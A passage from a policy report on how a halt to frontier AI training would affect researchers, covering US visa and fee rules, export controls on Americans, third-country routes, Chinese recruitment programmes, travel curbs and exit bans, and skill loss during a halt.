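| H-1B | Employer must pay the required wage | Up to 60 days; new job can start when the petition is filed | Uses half of the six-year limit |
| O-1 | No equivalent wage rule | Up to 60 days; new job must wait for approval | Renewable, with no fixed maximum |
| Post-study work (OPT) | Can stay while employed | 90 to 150 days of unemployment in total | Can use up the whole permission |
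| H-1B, with an approved green-card petition | As for H-1B | Up to 60 days, but usually keeps the place in the queue | H-1B can continue past six years while the queue lasts |

An approved petition is therefore still valuable after a layoff. A new employer has to sponsor the person again, but the person usually keeps their original place in the queue. Those whose final application has been pending for 180 days can generally move to a similar job without losing their place. According to SHRM, an association of personnel managers, the 2017 regulation that created the 60-day grace period also offered a temporary work permit to some people stuck in the queue who face "compelling circumstances". Officials decide these cases individually, and losing a job may not be enough to qualify.

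Some researchers could avoid depending on an employer by sponsoring themselves for a green card, either as people of extraordinary ability or because their work serves the national interest. Many frontier researchers might qualify. They would still have to wait in the queue and would need another immigration status in the meantime.

Layoffs would also make it harder for a laboratory to sponsor the employees who remained. A company generally has to consider workers it recently laid off from the same occupation before it can claim that no American is available for a job and sponsor someone for a green card. Pabian Law (2026) warns that recent layoffs can also bring closer scrutiny of H-1B filings. A laboratory that dismissed half its pretraining staff would therefore have trouble securing permanent residence for the half it most wanted to keep.

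The Department of Labor also wants to raise the minimum wages for sponsored workers, and its final rule reached the White House budget office in November, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes*. The March version would raise the minimum for the most experienced workers from the 67th to the 88th percentile of local pay in the occupation. Frontier researchers earn well above that level, so the change would mostly affect smaller employers. DHS also planned to cut the time students may stay after finishing a course from 60 days to 30, but a federal court blocked that rule on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect.

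### The dispute over H-1B fees

In September 2025 President Donald Trump issued a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment with certain new H-1B petitions. It mainly affected workers outside the United States who had no valid H-1B visa, according to NDTV Profit's *US Begins Clearing H-1B Petitions Without $100,000 Fee*. People already in the country could change to H-1B status, extend it or amend it without paying.

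Twenty states sued over President Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, and in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck it down, as reported in CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. In July the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to revive it.

In its July order, the court almost certainly only declined to suspend Sorokin's ruling during the appeal, as Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment* reports. This account is more likely because later reports still describe the appeal as pending. The headline of Chowdhury (2026), *Trump administration loses appeal over $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, suggests instead that the case was over, and Mondaq also describes a denied appeal.

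Trump extended the proclamation on 18 September 2026 until 21 September 2027, while the courts were still blocking it. At the end of September a federal judge in California blocked the fee again, including the extension, because the agencies had skipped the required rulemaking steps. The government has appealed that decision too. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* reports that officials have begun approving petitions filed without payment, although some remain stuck. The government says it will collect the fee if the courts lift the orders.

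In August 2026 DHS proposed a second, separate fee of $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual H-1B quota (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026). The fee would apply to both the regular quota of 65,000 visas and the additional 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities. It would not apply to extensions, changes of employer, or petitions from universities and other employers exempt from the quota.

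| Petition | $100,000 proclamation (blocked) | $103,265 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Company hires someone new from abroad | Pays | Pays |
| Company moves a graduate in the US from OPT to H-1B | Exempt | Pays |
| University hires someone new from abroad | Pays | Exempt |
| Laboratory extends a current worker's H-1B | Exempt | Exempt |
| H-1B worker in the US changes employer | Exempt | Exempt |
| Former H-1B worker returns from abroad with time left | Pays if the old visa has expired | Probably exempt |

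Mondaq calls the new fee broader than the old one, which is true for companies hiring foreign graduates of American universities, but it would exempt universities, which the old one did not. DHS would charge the new fee on top of other payments, so if it took effect and the government also won its appeals, a company hiring from abroad could owe $203,265 for one person.

DHS expects the new fee to raise about $8.8 billion a year, which is what 85,000 petitions at $103,265 each would bring in. The estimate therefore seems to assume that employers would still fill the whole quota. The comment period closed in September, and Nairametrics reported that DHS could finish the rule before the end of 2026. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

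Neither fee would hinder an idled H-1B researcher who found another American job. Both fees would make it more expensive to rebuild teams after a halt, particularly with people who had never worked in the United States. But $103,265 is small compared with a leading researcher's pay, so it is much more likely to stop a start-up from hiring a new graduate than to stop OpenAI from hiring a senior engineer.

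A third charge, which DHS proposed on 8 October in *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), would require universities to pay $70,000 for each student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. El Cronista's *F-1 students could face a $70,000 fee to work in the US* explains that the 24-month extension would count as a later period, a change of employer would not trigger a payment, and current participants would keep their work permission without paying. Universities could pass the cost on to students or employers. The proposal would take effect 60 days after DHS published a final version, which it does not appear to have done.

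An alliance of nearly 600 colleges that opposes the OPT fee cites an estimate that the number of students starting OPT would fall by 79% if universities had to pay the full $100,000 (The Indian Express, *$70k OPT fee could deter international students, hit US universities financially*). It also cites an October survey of 734 current and former foreign students, in which 69% said they probably or definitely would not have enrolled under the fee, though students may exaggerate in a survey about a charge they dislike. *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* (Shen, 2026) sets out the Chamber of Commerce's argument that DHS has no power to set a fee unrelated to the cost of running the programme.

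If the OPT fee survived, it would probably do more lasting harm to the American pool of researchers than the loss of the 60 days. Most of the conference authors working in the United States came from other countries, many for graduate study. A three-year halt would be long enough for a drop in student intake to reduce the supply of new researchers when training resumed.

### Stopping Americans from working for foreign laboratories

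US visa rules can't stop Americans from emigrating, though they can push foreigners to leave. The government has already restricted its citizens' work for foreign companies in a related industry, chipmaking. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at plants in China.

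The term "US person" covers American citizens, green-card holders, people with refugee or asylum status, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States. Restricted support includes servicing equipment and arranging shipments, so the rule could apply to an American engineer working in Wuhan even if nothing crossed the US border. Violating export controls can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

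Within days, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers withdrew engineers from Chinese plants. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies who were American citizens. Some people kept their jobs by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, reportedly gave up his US citizenship.

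A similar rule for AI could require a licence to help any foreign laboratory carry out training that the halt forbids. It would deter many Americans, especially those with families and property at home. But it would not cover H-1B researchers who had left the country, because they would no longer be US persons. Researchers forced out by visa rules could therefore join a foreign laboratory without a licence.

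The legal basis would also be weaker outside China. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act allows controls on what Americans do abroad in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military intelligence. The government justified the chip rule by pointing to the use of advanced computing in Chinese weapons. It would struggle to make that argument about a commercial laboratory in Britain or Singapore, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law. That law might face a free-speech challenge if it stopped people from sharing general knowledge as well as from running a training system.

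### Routes into third countries

An idled researcher could leave the United States for a country other than China. If the Carnegie Endowment's and The Economist's shares hold for the traced conference authors, roughly 800 to 1,100 of those working in the United States took their first degree outside both the United States and China. Many of them could go home without a visa. Others would need one, and several governments have designed visas for people like them. The table shows the main routes as they stood in 2025, though governments often revise the details.

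| Place | Main route for a senior researcher | Is a job offer needed? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Global Talent visa | No, but usually an endorsement from an approved body | Up to five years, renewable |
| Canada | Global Talent Stream | Yes | Depends on the job |
| European Union | Blue Card | Yes, for at least six months | Usually two years or more |
| Singapore | Overseas Networks & Expertise Pass | No, if recent pay was at least S$30,000 a month | Five years |
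| United Arab Emirates | Golden visa | Depends on the category, but no continuing sponsor | Ten years |

Processing time would matter to someone with 60 days left in the US. Canada aims to process Global Talent Stream applications in about two weeks, while endorsement and a visa for Britain can together take around two months. Individual countries issue the EU Blue Card, so the time varies, and Ireland and Denmark don't take part.

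In July 2023, Canada offered open work permits, valid with almost any employer, to H-1B holders in the United States. It received the maximum 10,000 applications in less than two days. This shows that many H-1B workers wanted an alternative, but not that they meant to move, because the permit gave them a fallback after a wave of technology layoffs. The Canadian government again promised a faster route for H-1B holders in its 2025 budget.

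Laboratories might transfer idled researchers to offices in third countries instead of dismissing them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in London. After a year abroad, a transferred researcher could qualify for an L-1, the US visa for transfers within a company. The L-1 has no annual quota, and neither H-1B fee applies to it. A one-year halt would be just long enough for a researcher to qualify.

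But if the halt bound American companies everywhere, researchers who transferred to London still could not do frontier work. They would be more drawn to a country outside the halt with enough computing power for frontier training. A run the size of OpenAI's largest would draw about 200 megawatts with current chips. Few countries other than the United States and China have a site of that size, but the United Arab Emirates is building one. The first 200 megawatts of a much larger campus in Abu Dhabi, developed with OpenAI and other American companies, were due in 2026. The country also has its own model developers and an AI university, and it can pay researchers very well.

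The chips for that campus come from American designers under US export licences, and American companies are to run much of it. Washington could therefore cut off chips, spare parts and software if the campus broke the halt. A country that already owned its chips would be harder to stop, though it would fall behind as newer chips came out. France is another possible host because it has nuclear power and Mistral, a leading European developer, but Mistral has had far less computing power than the largest American laboratories.

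A third country would need people as well as chips to become a serious competitor, but 200 of the idled researchers, about 3% to 7% of the total, could staff most of a frontier team. If the halt depended on the US and China alone, a few determined groups moving abroad would be a greater concern than the total number of emigrants. China's offer to foreign scientists includes the K visa, introduced in October 2025, but under a mutual halt China could not lawfully offer them frontier training.

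### What happened to American stem-cell scientists

The United States restricted a promising field of research in 2001, and social scientists have studied whether researchers in that field left the country. On 9 August that year, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. President Barack Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

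*Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), by the science-policy researcher Aaron Levine, found that stem-cell scientists in the United States were more likely to have received job offers, particularly from abroad, than biomedical scientists in less controversial fields. Foreign institutions had apparently seen a chance to recruit them, but demand for stem-cell scientists was growing everywhere, so some of the offers would probably have come without US restrictions on stem-cell research. The offers also don't show how many scientists moved. Levine's later work suggests that policy also affected which states these scientists preferred to work in.

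If the 2001 restriction on stem-cell research had driven many scientists abroad, American work in the field should have fallen behind and stayed behind. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compares the growth of American and foreign research building on the early stem-cell discoveries with growth in similar fields that the policy did not affect. American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level after 2001, but most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners accounted for the recovery.

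Together, the two studies suggest that foreign recruiters became more active while most scientists adapted without emigrating. Some did leave. Roger Pedersen moved from San Francisco to Cambridge in 2001, and the cancer geneticists Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins went to Singapore in 2006, partly because of the funding limits. Copeland and Jenkins moved back to the United States, to Houston, about five years later.

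The comparison with stem-cell scientists probably understates how strongly an exempt country would attract AI researchers during a halt. Stem-cell scientists could continue the restricted work at home with non-federal money, and in 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for it. An idled AI researcher could not lawfully continue at home, and could not easily collaborate from there instead of emigrating, because an American who advised a foreign training run from California would still be breaking the halt. Foreign stem-cell scientists could also keep their visas without doing the restricted work, as long as their universities kept employing them, whereas foreign AI researchers laid off by a laboratory would have 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave.

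## Recruitment back to China and China's limits on leaving

Many foreign researchers who lost their jobs in an American halt could go home, and the largest group of them is from China. The Chinese government has paid scientists to come back since the 1990s, and since 2025 Chinese technology companies have put several returnees in charge of large research teams. In 2026, however, the government began to restrict foreign travel by some leading AI researchers. Researchers considering a return during a halt would have to weigh the job on offer against the risk that they couldn't leave again.

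### State programmes for returnees

The Communist Party's Organisation Department, which handles senior appointments, launched the Thousand Talents plan in December 2008 to recruit scientists and entrepreneurs already established abroad, normally under 55 and at the level of a full professor. Recruits got a one-off payment of 1 million yuan, then worth about $146,000, and research money from the institution that hired them. The plan began with a target of about 2,000 people and had brought in around 7,000 by 2017.

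Some recruits to China's Thousand Talents Plan never moved there full time, because the plan also accepted people who spent only a couple of months a year in the country. David Zweig and Huiyao Wang concluded in *Can China Bring Back the Best?* (2013) that the plan had struggled to attract the most accomplished scientists full time. A visiting professor can still pass on knowledge, but a team training a large model needs people who are there every day.

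Young Thousand Talents, a branch for younger scientists, made its first awards in 2011 and required recipients to move to China full-time. Applicants had to be under 40, with a doctorate and normally at least three years of research experience abroad. Those selected received 500,000 yuan for living costs and 1 million to 3 million yuan for research, which universities and local governments often topped up.

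In the late 2010s American prosecutors and research agencies began investigating scientists who had joined these programmes, mostly over payments and posts they hadn't disclosed. China stopped publicising the recruits but went on recruiting. Reuters reported in 2023 that a programme called Qiming, under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had replaced Thousand Talents and covered sensitive fields such as chips. It offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. Qiming keeps its recruits' names secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of them work on AI.

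The National Natural Science Foundation of China runs a more open scheme, the overseas branch of its Excellent Young Scientists Fund. Winners must give up their foreign posts and work full time in China for at least three years.

| Programme | Started | Aimed at | Main offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand Talents | 2008 | Senior scientists and entrepreneurs, full or part time | 1 million yuan, plus research money |
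| Young Thousand Talents | 2011 | Scientists under 40 moving full time | 500,000 yuan for living costs, plus 1–3 million for research |
| Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas) | 2021 | Scientists under 40 moving full time | 1–3 million yuan for research |
| Qiming | By 2023 | Specialists in sensitive fields such as chips | Signing bonus of 3–5 million yuan, help with housing |
| K visa | October 2025 | Young foreign scientists and engineers | Entry without a sponsoring employer |

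The K visa is for foreigners, but that includes some people born in China. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) explains that a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and chooses to take another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one. An engineer from Shanghai who has become an American therefore generally needs a visa to move home. With a K visa, they could look for work after arriving, although it is unclear whether holders can take an ordinary job without a separate work permit.

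Chinese state money is small next to frontier salaries. Qiming's largest reported bonus is less than half of a year's pay at the outside job in the earlier example. The bonus would matter much more to a postdoctoral researcher, or to a recent graduate whose American work permission was running out. But the overseas fund takes applications only once a year, which is too slow for someone with 60 days to leave the United States. That person would first need a job offer from a Chinese company or university, and could apply for state money later.

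Joining one of these programmes can also limit a researcher's options in the United States. A 2022 law requires federal research agencies to bar participants in "malign foreign talent programmes" from the projects they fund. A professor with federal grants can therefore no longer safely try a part-time post in China before deciding whether to move. Few frontier researchers at companies depend on such grants, but an American laboratory might well refuse to rehire someone who had accepted Chinese state money.

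### How earlier returnees fared

The best evidence on who accepts these offers comes from the Young Thousand Talents programme. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) compared scientists who took up its awards with others who turned them down, and with similar Chinese scientists who stayed abroad. They published the results in *Science* as *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?*

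Before they moved, the returnees were strong researchers but, as a group, not among the very best. The best candidates tended to turn down offers, especially if they already had the position and funding to run their own group abroad. After moving, the returnees published more than comparable scientists who had stayed abroad, in journals of every quality level. Most of the gain was in papers on which they were the last author, who in laboratory sciences is usually the head of the group. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to more funding and larger teams.

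These results probably apply only loosely to AI. The programme mainly recruited academic scientists, for whom the main attraction is an independent laboratory, and paper counts are a poor measure of someone's contribution to a frontier model. Returnees may also have been more ambitious than scientists with similar records, in which case they would have made some of the gain without moving.

The pattern of refusals is probably more useful. The strongest scientists stayed abroad because they had good laboratories to lose. If a halt bound only the United States, an idled pretraining researcher would have much less to lose, and Chinese recruiters might for the first time find the very best people willing to listen. Under a mutual halt, recruiters could still offer more money and a larger team for permitted work, but they couldn't offer a frontier training run.

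### Offers from Chinese companies

Chinese companies can pay far more than the state, and they have also been offering returnees authority. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo describes several recent moves in *연구 지휘권·제조 공급망까지*.

| Researcher | Previous employer | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | Google, for 17 years | Head of basic research at ByteDance's Seed, its main AI group, from February 2025 |
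| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI | Chief AI scientist at Tencent, from December 2025 |
| Zhou Hao | Google DeepMind | Alibaba's Tongyi laboratory, from early 2026 |
| Tian Yonglong | Google DeepMind and OpenAI | In charge of Tencent's models that combine images and text, from July 2026 |

Wu had worked on Google's translation system and its Gemini models and become vice-president of research at DeepMind. At ByteDance he reports directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo. Yao is much younger and is known for ReAct, a method that lets a language model alternate between reasoning and using tools such as a search engine. Tencent gave him control of both its language models and the computing systems that train and run them, which few people his age would have had at OpenAI.

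Recruiters told the Financial Times that Chinese offers are sometimes worth more than Silicon Valley ones after tax and living costs. Housing, children's schooling and distance from parents also affect where researchers choose to work. Lu Zhang, founder of the investment firm Fusion Fund, still considers Silicon Valley the best place to raise money quickly, find good colleagues and test new ideas.

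Robotics is the field where China's appeal depends least on frontier training. Shenzhen has more than 100 companies making humanoid robots, and engineers there can get parts and repairs almost immediately. Jiang Xu, who worked at OpenAI from 2019 to 2023, founded the robotics start-up Light Origins in the city in 2024 and has described the supply chain as a distinctive Chinese strength. Since the narrower halts would leave most robotics work legal, offers to do that work in China would lose little of their value.

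A company that recruits a senior researcher back to China may soon lose them again, possibly to a rival there. Pang Tianyu, for example, reportedly left Tencent within nine months of joining it from a Singapore laboratory. His case is weak evidence about people leaving American laboratories, since he had not come from one.

The evidence usually cited for a rise in returns to China is a count of about 30 moves in the year to April 2026, up from single digits the year before. The count comes from three headhunters in China and San Francisco, who told the Financial Times about moves they had helped arrange. It leaves out people whom companies approached directly, people who arranged their own moves, and people who left China. It may also have risen simply because Chinese companies had begun to use recruiters more.

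Thirty people may be no more than the number who go to China in a normal year. By the earlier estimates, about 2,900 of the NeurIPS authors working in the United States went to college in China. If they left at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, about 1.7% a year, around 50 would go to China each year. Because that rate comes from a small group, the true figure could be between 30 and 90.

The count therefore can't show whether total returns rose. It does suggest that Chinese companies now pay intermediaries to find experienced people in American labs, which they seem to have done much less before 2025. Those intermediaries would already be in place when a halt began.

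In the longer run, fewer people may be available to return because fewer are leaving. A careers official at Tsinghua University told the Financial Times that about 20% of its engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from about half before the pandemic. More than half of the graduates of Tsinghua's elite computing class, which Yao attended, were working in China when the university counted them in late 2025. The people recruiters can bring back are therefore largely those who left years ago.

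### Reasons to leave the United States

Some researchers would be moving as much to leave the United States as to return to China. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. News reports still quote these figures, but the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, ran the survey from December 2021 to March 2022. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that had led to charges against many academics, in February 2022.

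The respondents were university faculty who chose to answer, and frightened people may have been more likely to reply. A large part of their worry was scrutiny over federal grants, which company researchers don't face to the same extent. The question about leaving covered any destination and asked only whether people had considered it. Most people who consider leaving evidently don't go, since the large majority of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed through the same period.

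Departures increased before the survey. Segye Ilbo, citing figures from Stanford University's centre on China's economy, reports that 900 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States left the country in 2010, and 2,621 left in 2021. About 67% of those who left in 2021, roughly 1,750 people, went to mainland China or Hong Kong. These figures cover all the sciences, and some of the increase must come from growth in the number of Chinese scientists working in America. Still, the rise in departures is consistent with the survey, and if a halt caused foreign researchers to lose their visas, many of them would have a more pressing reason to leave than any in the survey.

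### Travel approval for AI staff

The Chinese government has begun to control foreign travel by people who work on advanced AI. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that officials had told some staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. The people affected include start-up founders, researchers and executives, according to The Straits Times' republished version of the report, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose them by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer.

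China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies, who often have to hand in their passports. Extending these limits to private firms is unusual. Some private-sector AI engineers already had to report their travel plans. In 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, officials advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States.

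By September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg report. This makes it much harder to leave permanently, because a researcher allowed out for a conference could otherwise stay abroad and have their family follow.

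Both reports rest on anonymous sources, and the ministry of industry did not answer Bloomberg's questions about either. The sources couldn't say how many people the limits cover, or whether all of their families are included, but they expected officials to add more names. No public figure shows how often officials refuse a request, and the reports don't distinguish between a researcher who nearly always gets permission within a week and one who hasn't left the country in a year.

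The policy could also backfire. Bloomberg's sources suggested that engineers who want an international career might leave earlier, before they become important enough for officials to notice. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done well at bringing people back but that these moves "might be one way journeys". If researchers in the United States come to believe this, Chinese companies will have to pay more to attract them.

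### Exit bans and the rules of September 2026

An exit ban, which is stricter than a travel approval requirement, is an official order that stops a person from leaving the country. The person may learn of it only at the airport. The best-known AI case concerns Manus, a start-up that began in China and moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Chinese regulators barred two of its co-founders from leaving China while reviewing the sale, the Financial Times reported in March 2026. In April China blocked the deal, and Meta was ordered to unwind it.

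CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, mentions only a ban on Manus's chief executive. It cites a Reuters summary of the Financial Times report, whose headline refers to co-founders in the plural, so the account of a ban on two people seems more accurate.

The Manus founders had moved their company abroad, but the Chinese government could still act against them while they were in China. That would worry a returnee who planned to found a start-up in Shenzhen and later sell it to an American buyer.

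The State Council, China's cabinet, has since written the link between technology and exit bans into regulations, which took effect on 15 September 2026. News reports have sometimes been unclear about how long the bans last. In Xinhua's official text, *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), Article 4 lists three grounds for barring Chinese citizens from leaving, and only two of them have a time limit.

| Ground for the ban | Who decides | Length |
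|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities, including county-level police | Six months to three years after the detention ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that harm national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's provincial government after checks | Six months to three years after returning to China |
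| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | None stated |

The exit ban for technology violations is the one most likely to affect a frontier researcher, and it has no stated end. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*, published in The National Law Review, that the government had issued no detailed rules for applying it. A researcher under such a ban at the start of a three-year halt could still be under it when training resumed.

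The official text of China's new exit and entry rules lets county-level police stop people from leaving over document fraud or illegal crossings, but it reserves technology bans for central government departments. A local official who wanted to keep a promising AI team in the district couldn't impose one directly. UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*, a Taiwanese report, misses this distinction and describes the power to stop people from leaving as passing down to county-level police.

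The new rules may matter more for their clarity than for any new power. The 2013 law on leaving and entering China already let central departments bar anyone who might endanger national security and interests from leaving, and the authorities stopped the Manus founders months before the new rules existed. Article 4 of the new rules is narrower than the 2013 law because it requires both a violation and a possible danger. Its wording therefore doesn't support CISTEC's reading that it gives a clear legal basis for bans even where nobody has broken a specific rule.

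#### Who the rules are meant for

China's National Immigration Administration told Global Times that the new exit-entry rules would not affect tourism, family visits, study or business (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). China's internet regulator had already written that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, according to ABC News (*China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). An unnamed professor at China People's Police University told Global Times that normal business trips and academic exchanges fall outside Article 4, because both of its conditions must be met. The newspaper also compares the rules with American regulations that let the State Department refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to seriously damage national security.

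The reply is a plausible description of Article 4, but it doesn't address the concern about AI staff. According to Bloomberg's sources, some people need permission to travel because of their importance, even if they have committed no violation. Officials could keep every promise in the Global Times statement and still refuse to let DeepSeek's leading researchers travel.

The term "technological security" also gives officials considerable discretion. Article 6 normally requires them to tell the person in writing the facts, the reasons and how to appeal. They can skip this if telling the person might affect national security, which they could claim in almost any case about frontier AI. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, told AP that China now defines national security so broadly that people could easily face bans without even the procedural protections in the text (ETV Bharat,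 *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security*, 2026).

A researcher who leaves China might break its technology-trade rules without taking any files. Mondaq's lawyers write that nobody can lose the right to leave solely because of their job or employer. But they advise companies to consider whether conversations, remote access or cloud storage could count as sending controlled technology abroad. They recommend particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor, and they mention AI researchers as a group that needs attention. An engineer leaving a Chinese laboratory for a competitor in Abu Dhabi would closely match the cases they describe.

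Article 3 lets border officials ask travellers for documents and electronic data to check the purpose of a trip, and travellers must cooperate. An officer could therefore ask a researcher who says they are leaving on a business visit to show the contract behind it, and a false answer is itself a reason to refuse exit.

China doesn't publish its exit bans on AI researchers, so there is no good count of them. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (Globe and Mail, 2026) cites the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders, which found about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier. Officials therefore use exit bans routinely, but we can't tell from this figure how many AI researchers are under one, because courts often impose them in ordinary legal disputes and a ban by the commerce ministry wouldn't need a verdict.

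### Going back during a mutual halt

If the United States halted alone, a Chinese company could offer an idled researcher the work they had trained for. Under a mutual halt, the company's own frontier researchers would be idle too. It could still offer a salary, a senior title, work on products or robotics, and a place on the team when training resumed.

The earlier worked example can illustrate the difference with rough numbers. Suppose a Chinese laboratory matches the outside pay of $1.5 million a year, moving to China costs $1.5 million, and permitted work is worth $0.5 million a year to the researcher and frontier work $0.8 million. As before, every figure is invented and the share price doesn't change. The table gives the value of each choice over three years, in millions of dollars.

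| Choice on the first day of the halt | One-year halt | Three-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the halted American laboratory | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Take an ordinary job in the United States | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Join a Chinese laboratory, mutual halt | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Join a Chinese laboratory, American halt only | 5.4 | 5.4 |

In a one-year mutual halt, the Chinese offer is worse than either staying idle or taking an ordinary American job. In a three-year mutual halt, it is worth the same as staying idle and $1 million less than the American job. If only the United States halted for three years, the Chinese offer would come within $0.1 million of the American job, so a slightly better title or salary could decide which one a researcher takes.

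None of these values includes the risk of being unable to leave. Suppose that after the three years the researcher has a 40% chance of wanting to go back to the United States, that doing so would then be worth $3 million to them, and that China would stop half of those who tried. The expected loss is

$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 3 = 0.6 \text{ million dollars.}$$

In a three-year mutual halt, the Chinese laboratory would then have to pay $1.6 million more in total, or about $530,000 a year, to match the ordinary American job. Large companies could pay that for a few dozen people. But nobody knows the real chance of refusal, and a researcher who thought it was near 100% would want twice as much compensation for that risk.

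A company can't easily remove the risk of travel restrictions for the people it wants most. Officials decide which staff need approval to travel based on how important they are, so a job like Wu's or Yao's almost certainly makes a person more likely to need it. A junior engineer who went home for an ordinary product job would probably face fewer restrictions, but would also be less useful when training resumed.

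Chinese citizens who could keep working in the United States during a mutual halt would have good reason to wait before returning. They could go home at any time, but would need official permission to leave again. Because frontier work would have stopped in China too, going early would bring little beyond an earlier start on pay and a title. They might do better to return a few months before training resumed, when Chinese laboratories would be rebuilding their teams and offering the most.

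Under American visa rules, someone on an H-1B who couldn't find a new sponsor within 60 days would lose the option of an ordinary American job, and every remaining choice would involve moving abroad. China would then compete with Britain, Canada or Singapore, and settling there would probably cost a person with parents and friends in Beijing less than the $1.5 million in the example. Tighter American visa rules would therefore probably send more researchers to China during a mutual halt than any improvement Chinese companies could make to their offers.

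A China-born researcher's citizenship determines which government could restrict them. The last column below applies only if Congress or the Commerce Department extends something like the 2022 chip rule to AI training, which neither has done.

| Status of a researcher born in China | Chinese exit ban for technology violations | An American ban on helping foreign training |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B holder who has left the United States | Applies | Doesn't apply |
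| Holder of a green card | Applies | Applies while they keep the card |
| American citizen | Doesn't apply | Applies |

China could still stop some American citizens from leaving. CISTEC notes that the 2013 law allows this for foreigners who are suspects or defendants in a criminal case, and an export-control prosecution would count. But an American passport would remove the risk of a ban under Article 4, so naturalised Americans might be more willing than green-card holders to try a few years in China.

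#### Researchers trying to leave China

China's limits on leaving would also affect its own idled researchers, who might otherwise join a laboratory in a country outside the halt. The government would already know who they were, since the halt would require it to know which companies trained frontier models and where. It could add them to the list of people who need approval to leave without passing a law. The United States has no similar system.

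The time-limited ban for illegal acts abroad would do little to stop people who had already left. If Beijing treated work on a foreign training run as harmful to national security, a researcher who did such work during the halt could be barred from foreign travel for up to three years, but only after coming home. Many would stay away because of this threat, so China would lose some returnees when training resumed, including people who had kept up their frontier skills while everyone else was idle.

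Travel limits also wouldn't give idled researchers work. A Chinese company can keep a pretraining specialist more easily than an American one can, because Chinese law allows two-year non-competes and going abroad requires approval. But a specialist who can't leave may still move to a bank or a game studio in Shenzhen, and after three years there would still be counted among China's AI researchers without being ready to restart a frontier run.

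## Keeping skills and teams together while training is stopped

A laboratory could keep all its researchers through a three-year halt and still struggle to restart, because people get worse at work they don't do. How much skill the laboratory would lose depends on how much of the work people can write down and on what the researchers do during the halt.

### What fades when the large runs stop

Someone in charge of a large pretraining run watches the model's error fall for weeks or months. If the error suddenly jumps, they have to decide quickly whether a chip has failed, some of the data is corrupt or the training settings are too aggressive. A wrong guess can waste days of work on many thousands of chips. People learn to make these guesses mainly by working on earlier runs, and few researchers have worked on more than a handful.

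Much of what a researcher knows applies only to their own laboratory, such as why the training code contains an odd workaround or which network faults tend to come before a crash. Teams also develop shared habits, such as whom to wake when a run stalls and whose prediction to trust when two small experiments disagree. If half the team leaves, most of those habits are lost, even if those who remain are as skilled as before.

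Most of this is tacit knowledge, which people have not put fully into words and perhaps can't, so documents alone can't pass it on. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that building nuclear weapons depends heavily on such knowledge. They wrote that if countries stopped designing weapons and trained no new designers, anyone who started again would partly have to reinvent the technology.

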